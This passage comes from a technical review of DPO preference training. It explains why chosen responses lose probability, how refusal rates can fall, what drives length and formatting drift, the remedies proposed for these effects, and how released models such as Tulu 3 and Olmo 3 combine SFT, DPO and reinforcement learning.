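The coupling is stronger when the two answers share text. *Challenges of Sample Inefficiency (CSI)* describes two solutions for the volume of a box that are identical except that one gives 600 cubic centimetres and the other 500. The shared text before the first wrong digit cancels in the margin, so the loss does not keep its probability high. After that digit, DPO raises the probability of words such as "cubic centimetres" in one context and lowers it in an almost identical one. Training on this pair alone lowered the probability of both solutions more than training on a whole mathematics dataset.

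### Similar internal representations

Responses can also be similar inside the network without sharing many words. To predict each token, the network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding. It compares this with a vector for every token in the vocabulary, and the tokens whose vectors match best get the highest probability.

When each response is a single token, DPO moves the hidden embedding along the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's, which removes whatever the two have in common. For example, suppose "Never" is at −1.5, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1 on a single scale from disagreement to agreement. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the embedding by $-1 - (-1.5) = +0.5$, towards agreement. The score of "No" changes by −0.5 and that of "Never" by −0.75, so the margin between them grows as intended, but the score of "Yes" rises by 0.5.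 Real token vectors have many dimensions and change during training, but Razin and colleagues prove that the same kind of difference determines which tokens gain most.

They tested this on prompts that ask a model whether it would make a certain statement. After a round of SFT, they trained each model with DPO for 100 steps on one random prompt, and repeated this with up to ten prompts for each pair of tokens.

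| Model | Chosen over rejected | Largest fall in the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 85% to 1% | Yes, variants of No |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 65% to 44% | yes, Yeah, variants of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 99% to 3% | Variants of Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 98% to 39% | Maybe, No, Never, variants of Sure |

Each figure is the largest fall between any two points in training, so it can overstate the change from start to finish. In OLMo, "Yes" had gained 40 percentage points on average after five steps, but after 25 steps nearly all the probability was on "no" and "No" preceded by a space. In Llama, "Sure" ended the 100 steps 86 points more probable than it began. Reversals of meaning did occur, but they were brief. The experiment rules out some explanations, since a fall can occur with one prompt, one token per response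 and, in further runs, no SFT beforehand.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score called CHES (centred hidden embedding similarity). If $H_w$ and $H_l$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the positions in the chosen and rejected responses, then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w\cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This is the same comparison as in the gradient formula, but it needs only one forward pass over the data. They ranked pairs from UltraFeedback by this score and trained models on groups of 512. The higher a group's score, the more the likelihood of its chosen responses fell, while in the lowest-scoring groups it rose. The number of edits between the two responses in a pair did not predict these changes. Near-copies like the two box solutions are probably rare in UltraFeedback, so this finding doesn't refute the explanation from shared text, but it suggests that shared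 text explains little of the fall on ordinary chat data.

### The squeezing effect

A different mechanism depends on how likely the rejected response was to begin with. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, start from what happens at a single position when training pushes down one token:

1. The model has a raw score for every token, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.
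2. A push of size $s$ against a token with probability $p$ lowers its score by $s(1-p)$. An unlikely token therefore gets almost the full push.
3. The same push raises every other token's score by $s$ times that token's own probability, so the favourite gains most.
4. Softmax rescales everything to sum to 1. Tokens whose scores rose by less than average lose probability, even though training never pushed against them.

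The table shows the effect of a push of size 1 on an invented set of four tokens, first against the least likely token and then against the most likely.

| Token | Before | After pushing down D | After pushing down A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 88.7% | 74.3% |
| B | 15% | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| C | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.8% |
| D | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

Token D had a probability of only 0.1%, but pushing it down raised A's probability by almost nine percentage points, nearly all of which came from B and C. If a good answer starts with B, that answer is now little more than half as likely as before. Pushing down A instead spreads its probability over the other tokens.

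The upward push on the chosen response can prevent this. Where both responses continue the same text, the two pushes cancel for every token except the chosen and rejected ones. The squeezing effect arises after the responses diverge, when the rejected tokens follow different text from the chosen ones. It should therefore be worst with off-policy data, whose rejected responses the model would almost never write. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that process images and text, tracing the effect to "easy" rejected responses that already have low probability under the model.

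Ren and Sutherland investigated where the lost probability goes, using Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 5,000 pairs. During DPO, the chosen response, the rejected one and rephrasings of both all became less probable. They also summed the log-probability of the model's most probable token at each position in the chosen response, and this sum rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. Probability had become far more concentrated on tokens that were already the most probable, which may explain why some DPO models repeat the same phrases. However, developers normally use far fewer than eight passes, and in many runs the chosen response became more probable at first.

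### Training a model to refuse made it refuse less

In one experiment, Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models that already refused most harmful requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each model wrote two responses to each of about 370 unsafe prompts from a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not. If only one was a refusal, it became the chosen response. Otherwise, a small reward model picked the better one. They then trained each model on these pairs for one pass.

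On these same prompts, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on prompts held out from training. For example, when asked for an email to recruit retired women into a pyramid scheme, Llama refused in both of its original responses but wrote the email after training.

The preference pairs were the cause. In more than 70% of them, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the model to prefer one refusal to another. Lowering the probability of the rejected refusal also lowered the probability of refusals in general, as with "No" and "Never". IPO lowered the chosen responses' probability even further than DPO did, so the logistic loss isn't the cause.

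Razin and colleagues used harsh settings, trying five learning rates and choosing the largest that still reduced the loss, $5\times10^{-6}$. A developer who had checked refusals as well as the loss would have rejected that run. The result is still a serious warning, because the problem did not show up in the loss, and a developer trying to make a fairly safe model safer could easily build the same dataset.

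### How common the fall is in ordinary training

Later work finds the same pattern in many settings. In *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025), the chosen response's log-probability rises slowly and then declines, while the rejected response's falls throughout. *ACPO* (2026) reports that the chosen response's log-probability rises briefly and then declines markedly after step 1,000 in a model that answers questions about images. Chen and colleagues saw both log-probabilities fall when training Mistral 7B with DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites 11 papers that report the pattern, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (September 2026) still describes it as a critical issue.

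A developer who runs DPO on an SFT model should expect the probability of the chosen response to fall at some point. It is much less clear how often this does damage. Most of these papers come from researchers proposing a remedy, who have a reason to choose settings where the problem is visible. A curve of log-probabilities also doesn't show which responses have become more likely instead.

### Why some fall is expected

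*From r to Q* argues that the chosen responses *should* become less probable under the usual recipe. *From r to Q* (2024) starts from an identity for the average implicit reward over responses written by the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right] = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi\right)$$

The right-hand side is zero before training and negative after any change to the policy. For example, if the reference model gives two responses 50% each and the policy moves to 80% and 20%, the log-ratios are +0.47 and −0.92, which average −0.22. If SFT on the chosen responses has taught the reference model to write just like them, their average log-ratio also becomes negative after any change, so their probability has to fall for the policy to improve.

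An experiment with Pythia 2.8B on Reddit summaries supports this. After SFT, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected summaries declined during DPO. Without SFT, the implicit rewards of the chosen summaries stayed above zero. But a real SFT model only roughly matches its training data, and the identity doesn't determine how far the probability of the chosen responses will fall or what will replace them. The same paper adds that DPO then moves probability away from all the data towards extrapolated responses, which could lead to overfitting.

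A fall in a good answer's probability can also be a correction. Kim and colleagues show that a DPO step lowers a response's probability when the model's implied chance of that response winning is higher than the true chance. And if the best answer is better than anything in the dataset, as in Geng and colleagues' experiments with weak pairs, the chosen responses have to become less likely so that the best answer can become more likely.

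Win rates can rise even as DPO makes good answers less likely. In one of Ren and Sutherland's experiments, four passes of DPO made the chosen responses less probable, yet two judge models rated the DPO model's answers better than the SFT model's 67% and 64% of the time. Ren and Sutherland excluded answers that had degenerated into repetition, which somewhat favours DPO. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found no reliable gain from making the better responses more probable, and the best models were not those that gave good responses the highest probability and bad ones the lowest.

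A fall in the probability of good responses is harmful when that probability moves to worse ones. The danger is greatest when the model already behaves well, both responses in a pair are acceptable and the main alternative is bad. For example, if both responses refuse a harmful request, the main alternative is to comply. The danger is smaller with two decent summaries, because the alternative is usually another decent summary. To find out which case applies, a developer has to sample responses during training and check how the model behaves.

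### Adding an SFT term or a penalty

The most direct fix is to add the SFT term that Liu and colleagues used against overoptimisation. In the worked example, a tenth of the SFT loss would add 4.0 to the DPO loss at the start and 4.5 at the end. The total loss would rise from 4.69 to 4.76, so training would no longer favour the change.

In the refusal experiment, the SFT term stopped the refusal rate from falling, but the term doesn't guarantee better answers. *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation* found that it can raise the probability of the better responses too far, with worse results, and that it has little effect when it cannot change that probability.

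DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues proposed in 2024, subtracts a penalty from the margin, but only when the chosen response is less probable than under the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l) - \beta\lambda\max(0,\,-h_\theta(x,y_w))\big)\Big]$$

In the worked example, $h_\theta(x,y_w)$ is −5. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is $0.1 \times 5 \times 5 = 2.5$, the margin drops from 1.2 to −1.3 and the loss becomes 1.54, more than twice its starting value. Unlike an SFT term, the penalty disappears once the chosen response returns to its original probability, so it doesn't keep pulling the model towards the dataset. If *From r to Q* is right that a moderate fall is normal, a large $\lambda$ will also block some useful changes. Razin and colleagues tested the SFT term in their refusal experiment,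 but not this penalty.

Chen and colleagues rebalance the two pushes instead. In the gradient example with lengths 1 and 2 and a cosine of 0.6, the chosen response becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely if the upward push has between 1.2 and 3.3 times the weight of the downward one. DPO always weights them equally, whereas Chen and colleagues' method adjusts the ratio during training. They report better benchmark results in several settings. Removing the downward push altogether could weaken generalisation, since *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) suggests that this push may be part of the reason DPO generalises better than SFT.

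### Changing the pairs

Razin and colleagues got their best refusal rates by keeping only the 5% of pairs (about 18) with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Most of these pairs contained a refusal and a harmful answer. They also tried pairs of human-labelled responses from other models, each with one refusal and one harmful answer.

| Training | Change in chosen log-probability, Gemma | Llama | Refusal rate |
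|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on the 5% least similar pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

Filtering worked best even though the chosen responses still lost a lot of probability. With clearly different pairs, that probability presumably went to other refusals. This is the best evidence that where the probability goes matters more than how much the chosen responses lose. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more lowered the refusal rate again. The comparison didn't include a random 5% of the pairs, so it doesn't separate the effect of using better pairs from the effect of using fewer.

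On-policy pairs help reduce the squeezing effect, because the model gives its own responses a reasonable probability before DPO pushes one of them down. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) offers this as an explanation for why on-policy DPO often beats the off-policy version. But the refusal pairs were on-policy too. A model that nearly always refuses will usually write two refusals, and more sampling mostly produces more such pairs. On-policy sampling therefore needs a filter that keeps only pairs whose responses show a real difference in behaviour.

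Developers who have to use off-policy pairs can make the rejected responses more likely before DPO starts. Ren and Sutherland did this with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model by running SFT on both responses in each pair, then ran DPO as usual. Before DPO, their model was slightly worse than one trained with ordinary SFT, with a win rate of 47%. After four passes of DPO, it beat the model trained with the ordinary recipe in 69% of comparisons according to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 60% according to Claude 3 Haiku. The extra SFT examples may account for some of that gain, but other responses also lost probability more slowly during DPO, as the explanation predicts.

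## Why DPO-trained models write longer answers

Models usually write longer answers after DPO than before it. This is called verbosity drift when the answers do not improve in proportion to their length. Annotators and model judges lean towards longer answers, so the chosen responses in preference data are longer, on average, than the rejected ones. The DPO loss, which adds up log-probabilities over tokens, can then turn a small length difference in the data into a much larger one in the model's output.

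### Longer responses win more comparisons

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, counted words in several preference datasets. In about 50,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. With GPT-4 as the judge, the averages were 325 and 239 on AlpacaEval. They were closer in UltraFeedback, at 198 and 175, where GPT-4 rated specific qualities such as truthfulness instead of giving an overall verdict.

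These averages don't prove bias, because a longer answer often contains more of what the reader needs. Pairs of equally good answers are a better test. *AudioJudge* (2025) looked at pairs of spoken answers that people had rated as ties, and every model judge it tested favoured the longer answer.

Not all reward models favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on pairs of school mathematics solutions, one correct and one incorrect. An older model picked the correct solution 84% of the time when it was verbose and 50% when it was concise. Four newer models all did better when the correct solution was concise, so a dataset labelled by one of them might contain much less bias towards length, or even a bias towards brevity.

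### How the loss amplifies a difference in length

Suppose a model ends its response with the same probability $p$ after every token. For a response of $n$ tokens, the part of the log-probability that depends on $p$ is

$$n\log(1-p) + \log p$$

In this example, the chosen response has 100 tokens, the rejected one has 60, $\beta = 0.1$, and the reference model ends a response with probability $p = 2\%$ at each token. Both responses end once, so $\log p$ cancels in the margin. The $\log(1-p)$ term doesn't cancel, because the chosen response has 40 more tokens. The table shows the effect of changing only $p$ during training.

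| $p$ | Average length of new responses | SFT loss on the chosen response | DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | about 50 | 5.93 | 0 |
| 1% | about 100 | 5.61 | 0.041 |
| 0.5% | about 200 | 5.80 | 0.061 |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 7.01 | 0.077 |

The SFT loss is lowest when new responses average about 100 tokens, the length of the example. The DPO margin keeps growing as responses get longer, even far beyond the length of either response in the pair. If the shorter response were chosen, DPO would instead push towards ever shorter answers. The DPO loss doesn't inherently favour longer or shorter responses, but it amplifies whichever direction is more common in the data. Each pair has a small effect, but thousands of pairs can push length in the same direction, while what makes the content better differs from prompt to prompt.

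In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) tested the role of the loss with two sets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The chosen response was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. Tulu 2 13B averaged 49.7 on five benchmarks before training, 51.0 after DPO on the first set and 40.6 after DPO on the second, where its instruction-following score fell from 37.2 to 6.0. They then repeated the second run with SamPO, their version of the loss, which computes the margin from an equal number of randomly sampled tokens in each response. The model averaged 49.7, the same as before training. Both runs used the same pairs, so the ordinary loss must account for most of the drop.

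Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) offer a different, less convincing derivation in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and find that the less probable response, usually the longer one, has the larger derivative because its derivative is divided by a smaller probability. But training changes the network's weights, and this division by the probability cancels out of the gradient with respect to the weights.

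### How far the answers outgrew the data

Park et al. (2024) made the first close study of the problem in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Pythia 2.8B on the same kinds of dialogue and Reddit summaries that the original DPO experiments used. The chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 in summaries. After DPO, the model's answers were about twice as long on average, and many were longer than almost anything in the data, with a smaller $\beta$ producing even longer answers.

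Park and colleagues added a length penalty to the DPO loss to find out how much of DPO's improvement depended on length. The answers became much shorter, but their win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose only slightly on dialogue and fell only slightly on summaries. Neither change was statistically significant. Most of the improvement therefore remained, even though GPT-4 is known to favour long answers.

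Among models whose answers were equally long, a penalised model with a small $\beta$ had a win rate nearly 20% higher on dialogue, and 15% higher on summaries, than an unpenalised model that kept its answers short with a large $\beta$. Raising $\beta$ is thus a worse way to control length than a penalty, because it also restrains every other change to the model.

### Length and the implicit reward

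Park and colleagues also measured how closely the implicit reward correlated with response length. Length had little or no relation to reward for responses in the dataset, but it explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward for the model's own responses. They conclude that DPO extrapolates a weak preference for longer responses to responses unlike those it was trained on.

Some of the link between length and reward in generated text is automatic, because the log-ratio is summed over tokens. If training raises the log-probability of a typical generated token by 0.1, a 100-token response gains 10 and a 200-token response gains 20, regardless of quality. The link is therefore weaker evidence of a learned preference than it appears.

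In their study of overoptimisation, Rafailov and colleagues ran the same regression across model sizes and values of $\beta$. Length explained much more of the implicit reward in the 1-billion-parameter model than in the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter ones. It also explained more when the KL budget was tighter. They suggest that a model with limited capacity or a tight KL budget relies first on simple features such as length.

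This is consistent with Park and colleagues' finding that a looser constraint produces longer answers. A tightly constrained model may learn little and lengthen its answers only slightly, but the added length may still be a large share of what it learned.

### Comparison with SFT

SFT tends to copy the length of its examples, as in the end-token calculation, so long demonstrations also produce long answers. DPO can make answers longer still. In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) used MultiPref, a dataset of judgements by 227 human annotators, to run SFT on the preferred responses and then DPO on the same comparisons. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the annotators preferred the longer one about 73% of the time. After SFT, answers averaged 289 tokens for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 310 for Llama 3.1 8B. DPO added 96 and 68 tokens, or 33% and 22%.

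Liu and colleagues also found that answers grew longer in six models trained on UltraFeedback, by between 8% and 41% on AlpacaEval. But two teams can get different results from the same model and dataset. Llama 3 8B Instruct's answers grew from 326 to 393 tokens in Liu and colleagues' experiment but stayed at about 420 in Lu and colleagues'. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), DPO shortened an SFT model's answers on ArenaHard from 1,254 tokens to 921, while its win rate rose from 9.9% to 38.5%. A developer cannot assume that DPO will always lengthen answers, or that a given recipe will prevent it.

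### How length distorts sample efficiency and rankings

A model can learn to write longer answers from relatively few pairs. If the judge favours longer answers, the win rate jumps early and DPO looks more sample-efficient than it is. In Park and colleagues' dialogue run, answers nearly doubled in length within the first tenth of a pass through the data, or roughly 16,000 pairs, and the win rate peaked there. With a length penalty, the win rate kept rising through two full passes and ended higher, with answers about half as long, so 16,000 pairs had not been enough.

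Park and colleagues blame the early peak on length and the judge's bias. Ordinary overoptimisation may also have contributed, since the penalised model stayed much closer to the reference model.

The table shows Lu and colleagues' AlpacaEval results for Tulu 2 13B, with and without length control.

| Training | Average tokens | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 262 | 5.1% | 10.0% |
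| DPO | 372 | 10.7% | 15.0% |
| Iterative DPO | 400 | 12.2% | 14.2% |
| DPO with an SFT term | 308 | 7.7% | 13.5% |
| DPO with a length penalty | 250 | 7.5% | 13.4% |
| SamPO | 339 | 11.8% | 17.6% |

Iterative DPO scores higher than ordinary DPO on the raw score and lower after length control, though both differences are small enough to be chance. The length penalty seems to lower the raw score by 3.2 points but the length-controlled score by only 1.6. DPO's gain over SFT is about five points on both scores, so length doesn't explain it.

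*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) reviews earlier work and concludes that most of RLHF's apparent gain over SFT in chat came from longer answers. That does not seem to hold for every recent DPO model. The *Olmo 3* developers took steps against length bias in their preference pairs, and the length-controlled win rate of their 7-billion-parameter instruction model still rose from 21.8% after SFT to 43.3% after DPO.

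Length control can also affect comparisons of datasets. Geng and colleagues found that a model trained on labels from GPT-4o wrote answers about 200 characters longer than one trained on labels based on model size, and they attribute its lower AlpacaEval score to the length correction. The lower score may be a fair penalty for padding or an excessive one for useful detail. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an alternative called AdapAlpaca, which compares each answer with a reference answer of similar length and so doesn't need a regression to estimate how length affects the score.

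A judge biased towards longer answers often favours a DPO model over an SFT model, because the DPO model usually writes more. Judge bias mattered less in *AudioJudge*, where the judge's rankings of systems still correlated above 0.9 with human rankings, because the bias mainly affected close pairs and no system benefited from it more than the others.

### A length penalty in the loss

Park and colleagues' penalty, usually known as R-DPO, subtracts $\alpha$ times the number of tokens from the reward in the RLHF objective. Following the usual derivation then gives

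$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,h_\theta(x,y_w) - \beta\,h_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha\,(|y_w| - |y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

The penalty has a plus sign so that a longer chosen response starts with a positive margin, which leaves the policy less to learn from the pair. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the pair's initial weight falls from 0.50 to 0.40 if the chosen response is 40 tokens longer than the rejected one, and rises to 0.60 if it is 40 tokens shorter.

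$\alpha$ is hard to choose. On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that setting it to 0.005 removed 77% to 89% of the length that DPO had added, but the implicit reward then slightly favoured shorter responses. At 0.02, answers from the 0.5-billion-parameter model collapsed to 138 tokens. In Liu and colleagues' tests, R-DPO scored below ordinary DPO on MT-Bench, a set of 80 varied questions, for five of the six models. Rafailov and colleagues found that the penalty doesn't stop overoptimisation, and that with a tight KL budget it gave a lower win rate than ordinary DPO.

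### Per-token averages and down-weighted tokens

SimPO's per-token averaging only partly solves the problem. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, SimPO's AlpacaEval answers were shorter than DPO's for all six models, but its length-controlled win rate was higher for only three. Averaging also doesn't remove the incentive in the end-token example, because a less likely end token lowers the average log-probability of a 60-token response more than that of a 100-token one, so the margin still grows.

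Without a reference model, SimPO can also shorten answers far too much. On dialogue, Lu and colleagues' SimPO model averaged 15 tokens per answer, against 250 for DPO, and sometimes replied only "Sure!" GPT-4 still preferred its answers to the SFT model's 79% of the time, compared with 74% for DPO, so model judges evidently don't favour longer answers on every task.

A less drastic option is to keep the reference model but average the log-ratios over tokens instead of summing them. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this version for OLMo 2, with $\beta = 5$ to compensate for the averages being much smaller than the sums. When Lu and colleagues averaged the log-ratios on Tulu 2, answers were 24% shorter than with DPO and the length-controlled win rate was half a point lower.

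Liu and colleagues' method, LD-DPO, gives less weight to the extra tokens in the longer response. If the chosen response has 100 tokens and the rejected one 60, the last 40 tokens of the chosen response might count half as much as the rest. Answers were 8% to 38% shorter than with DPO, and length-controlled win rates were higher for all six models, rising from 40.2% to 44.0% for Llama 3 8B Instruct. Ignoring the extra tokens gave worse results, since they also contain useful content. The best weight differed between models, and Liu and colleagues chose it by benchmark score, which favours their method over DPO in the comparison.

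SamPO did well in Lu and colleagues' own tests, but not in an independent one. On MultiPref, Ferrara and colleagues found that SamPO led to longer answers than DPO. For the smaller model, the lengths were 421 tokens with SamPO and 385 with DPO.

### Changing the pairs or modelling the bias

Developers can also remove the length difference from the data, but this does not always work. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), the judge preferred the shorter response in 68% of pairs. After DPO on 240 pairs, the median answer had 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. Balancing lengths across the whole dataset did not help. Even training on pairs whose responses were within 30 characters of each other produced answers that were too short, because the colloquial style that the judge preferred is itself brief. Adding a small SFT term raised the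 median to 156 characters. A larger term raised it to 173, but the model lost the style that the training was meant to teach.

This is the opposite of verbosity drift, and it supports the view that DPO amplifies whichever direction the labels favour. It also shows why filtering has limits, because when another feature correlates with length, matching the lengths of the paired answers doesn't remove the pressure on length. Strict filtering also discards many usable pairs.

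Ferrara and colleagues leave the preference pairs unchanged and add a learned bias term to the margin whenever one response is much longer than the other. The term absorbs part of the annotators' preference for length, so the policy learns less of it. This removed about half of the length that DPO had added, without moving the policy further from the reference model. They can't say whether half is the right amount. They prove that nobody can tell from the labels alone whether annotators are biased towards long answers or the long answers really are better, so somebody has to decide how much to value length.

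### Headings, lists and other surface features

Judges reward formatting as well as length. Zhang and colleagues made pairs of answers that differed only in formatting, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with a list about 76%. They then used several reward models to label responses written by Llama 3 8B Instruct, and trained Llama on the labelled responses with DPO. Bold text and lists became more common every time, even with a reward model whose training data contained neither. Adding list-favouring pairs equal to only 0.7% of the dataset raised a reward model's preference for lists from 51% to 77.5%.

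Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings showed how extreme this drift can become when nothing else separates the responses. The drift was smaller with ordinary human labels. MultiPref's annotators favoured formatted answers about as strongly as long ones, but DPO raised the share of answers with formatting only from 58% to 62% in the smaller model and from 56% to 57% in the larger one, both within the variation between runs. Ferrara and colleagues adjusted these shares for length, which excludes any formatting that came with longer answers. The implicit reward still reflected the annotators' preference for formatting, which suggests that a preference can be present in the model before it shows in the text.

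Correcting one feature can also make another worse. When the strong length penalty cut answers to 138 tokens, the share of answers with formatting rose to 70%, higher than after ordinary DPO. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) found that correcting for style made answers longer. Ordinary DPO taught a model to answer reading questions in about 15 words, like the chosen responses. A version designed to ignore style produced answers of 200 words at its best checkpoint and 382 by the end of training, when some answers repeated one sentence until they reached the length limit.

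## How released models combine the two methods

Developers who publish their recipes usually start with SFT, and those who add DPO use fewer examples for it. In the best-documented recent models, demonstrations outnumber preference pairs by between 3 and 11 to one. In Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments with budgets of up to 20,000 examples, however, the best mixture had more preference pairs than demonstrations. DPO typically raises the average benchmark score by a few points and chat scores by much more. Developers have since shifted much of post-training to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Some now use DPO to prepare a model for that stage or to finish training afterwards, while NVIDIA's recent models have no DPO stage.

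### Zephyr and Llama 3

*Zephyr* (2023) describes an early recipe that needed no new human labels. Its developers fine-tuned Mistral 7B on UltraChat, a set of machine-written conversations, and then ran DPO on response pairs from UltraFeedback that GPT-4 had scored. The result beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on MT-Bench. GPT-4 also judges MT-Bench, so some of that lead may reflect its scoring biases.

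*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of training, each with new SFT data and new preference labels from human annotators. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference labels collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO, and discarded pairs whose responses were too similar in quality. According to the review *LLMs4All* (2025), Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO took less computation on large models and performed better.

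### Tulu 3

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) published the data, code and scores for every stage of their recipe. The team, mainly from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, started from the Llama 3.1 base models. They ran SFT on 939,344 prompts, with responses from people or strong models such as GPT-4o.

For the preference data, four models drawn from a pool answered each prompt. GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the chosen response, and a random lower-scoring one became the rejected response. This gave 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one. Geng and colleagues estimate that the smaller set cost $10,000, or nearly 4 cents per pair, partly because every prompt needed 16 ratings. The last stage was reinforcement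 learning on 29,946 prompts with answers that a program could check.

| Test | 8B: SFT | DPO | RL | 70B: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 benchmarks | 60.6 | 64.7 | 65.1 | 72.6 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 12.4 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 26.3 | 49.6 | 49.8 |
| Competition mathematics | 31.5 | 42.0 | 43.7 | 53.7 | 62.3 | 63.0 |
| Instruction following | 72.8 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 83.2 |
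| Safety | 93.1 | 87.2 | 85.5 | 94.4 | 89.0 | 88.3 |

AlpacaEval accounts for 43% of DPO's average gain on the smaller model and 54% on the larger one. Safety scores fell at both sizes, possibly because the four ratings GPT-4o gave did not include harmlessness. On a 405-billion-parameter version, DPO raised the average score from 77.5 to 79.6 but lowered the competition mathematics score from 63.4 to 59.9. Reinforcement learning then raised the mathematics score to 67.3.

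These scores start after SFT, so they don't show how much SFT added to the base model. The choice of demonstrations matters, though. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model averaged 48.3 after SFT on the older Tulu 2 data and about 60 after SFT on the new data, a difference nearly three times DPO's total gain.

Lambert and colleagues also tested what makes preference data useful. More unique prompts improved the DPO model, but forming 383,000 pairs instead of 64,000 from the same UltraFeedback prompts made no difference on average. Replacing GPT-4o with any of four other judges changed the average score by at most 0.7 points.

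Lambert and colleagues chose DPO partly for convenience. In an early test, they started from an SFT model with an average score of 55.7. SimPO reached 52.9 at best, ordinary DPO 55.2 and PPO 55.5. Only DPO with log-ratios averaged over tokens beat the SFT model, and its six runs ranged from 46.8 to 57.3. Ordinary DPO had only one run, so the test doesn't show that averaging is better. In a later comparison, PPO scored slightly below DPO and took 28 hours on two machines, while DPO took about 4 hours on one. They accept that more tuning might have improved PPO, but call DPO the more economical choice.

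### Olmo 3

The same institute's Olmo 3 models go through the same three stages. The Think version reasons at length before it answers, and the Instruct version answers directly. The table shows the data for the 7-billion-parameter models.

| Model | SFT examples | Preference pairs | Labels | RL prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 2,268,468 | 200,000 | Model size | 104,869 |
| Instruct | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | About half model size, half a GPT judge | 171,950 |

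The preference pairs were labelled by model size, following Geng and colleagues. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one. Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT model, which had already learned from the larger set of demonstrations.

The *Olmo 3* developers also ran SFT on the chosen responses, a control that few recipes include. It lowered the average score of a development version of the Think model from 70.3 to 64.5, with a drop on all ten tests, while DPO on the full pairs raised the average to 72.9. The failure of SFT is surprising because Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, averages 83.2 on these tests, and in Geng and colleagues' experiments SFT helped when a stronger model wrote the responses. The developers suspect that the new responses were worse than the demonstrations the model had already been trained on. If so, SFT on a stronger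 model's responses helps only if they are better than the earlier training data.

The scores for the 32-billion-parameter models show that the stages improve different things:

| Test | Think: SFT | DPO | RL | Longer RL | Instruct: SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |
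| IFBench (instruction following) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |

DPO brought the largest gains in chat, but reinforcement learning then reversed part of them. After the longer reinforcement learning run, the Think model's AlpacaEval score was back where it had been before DPO.

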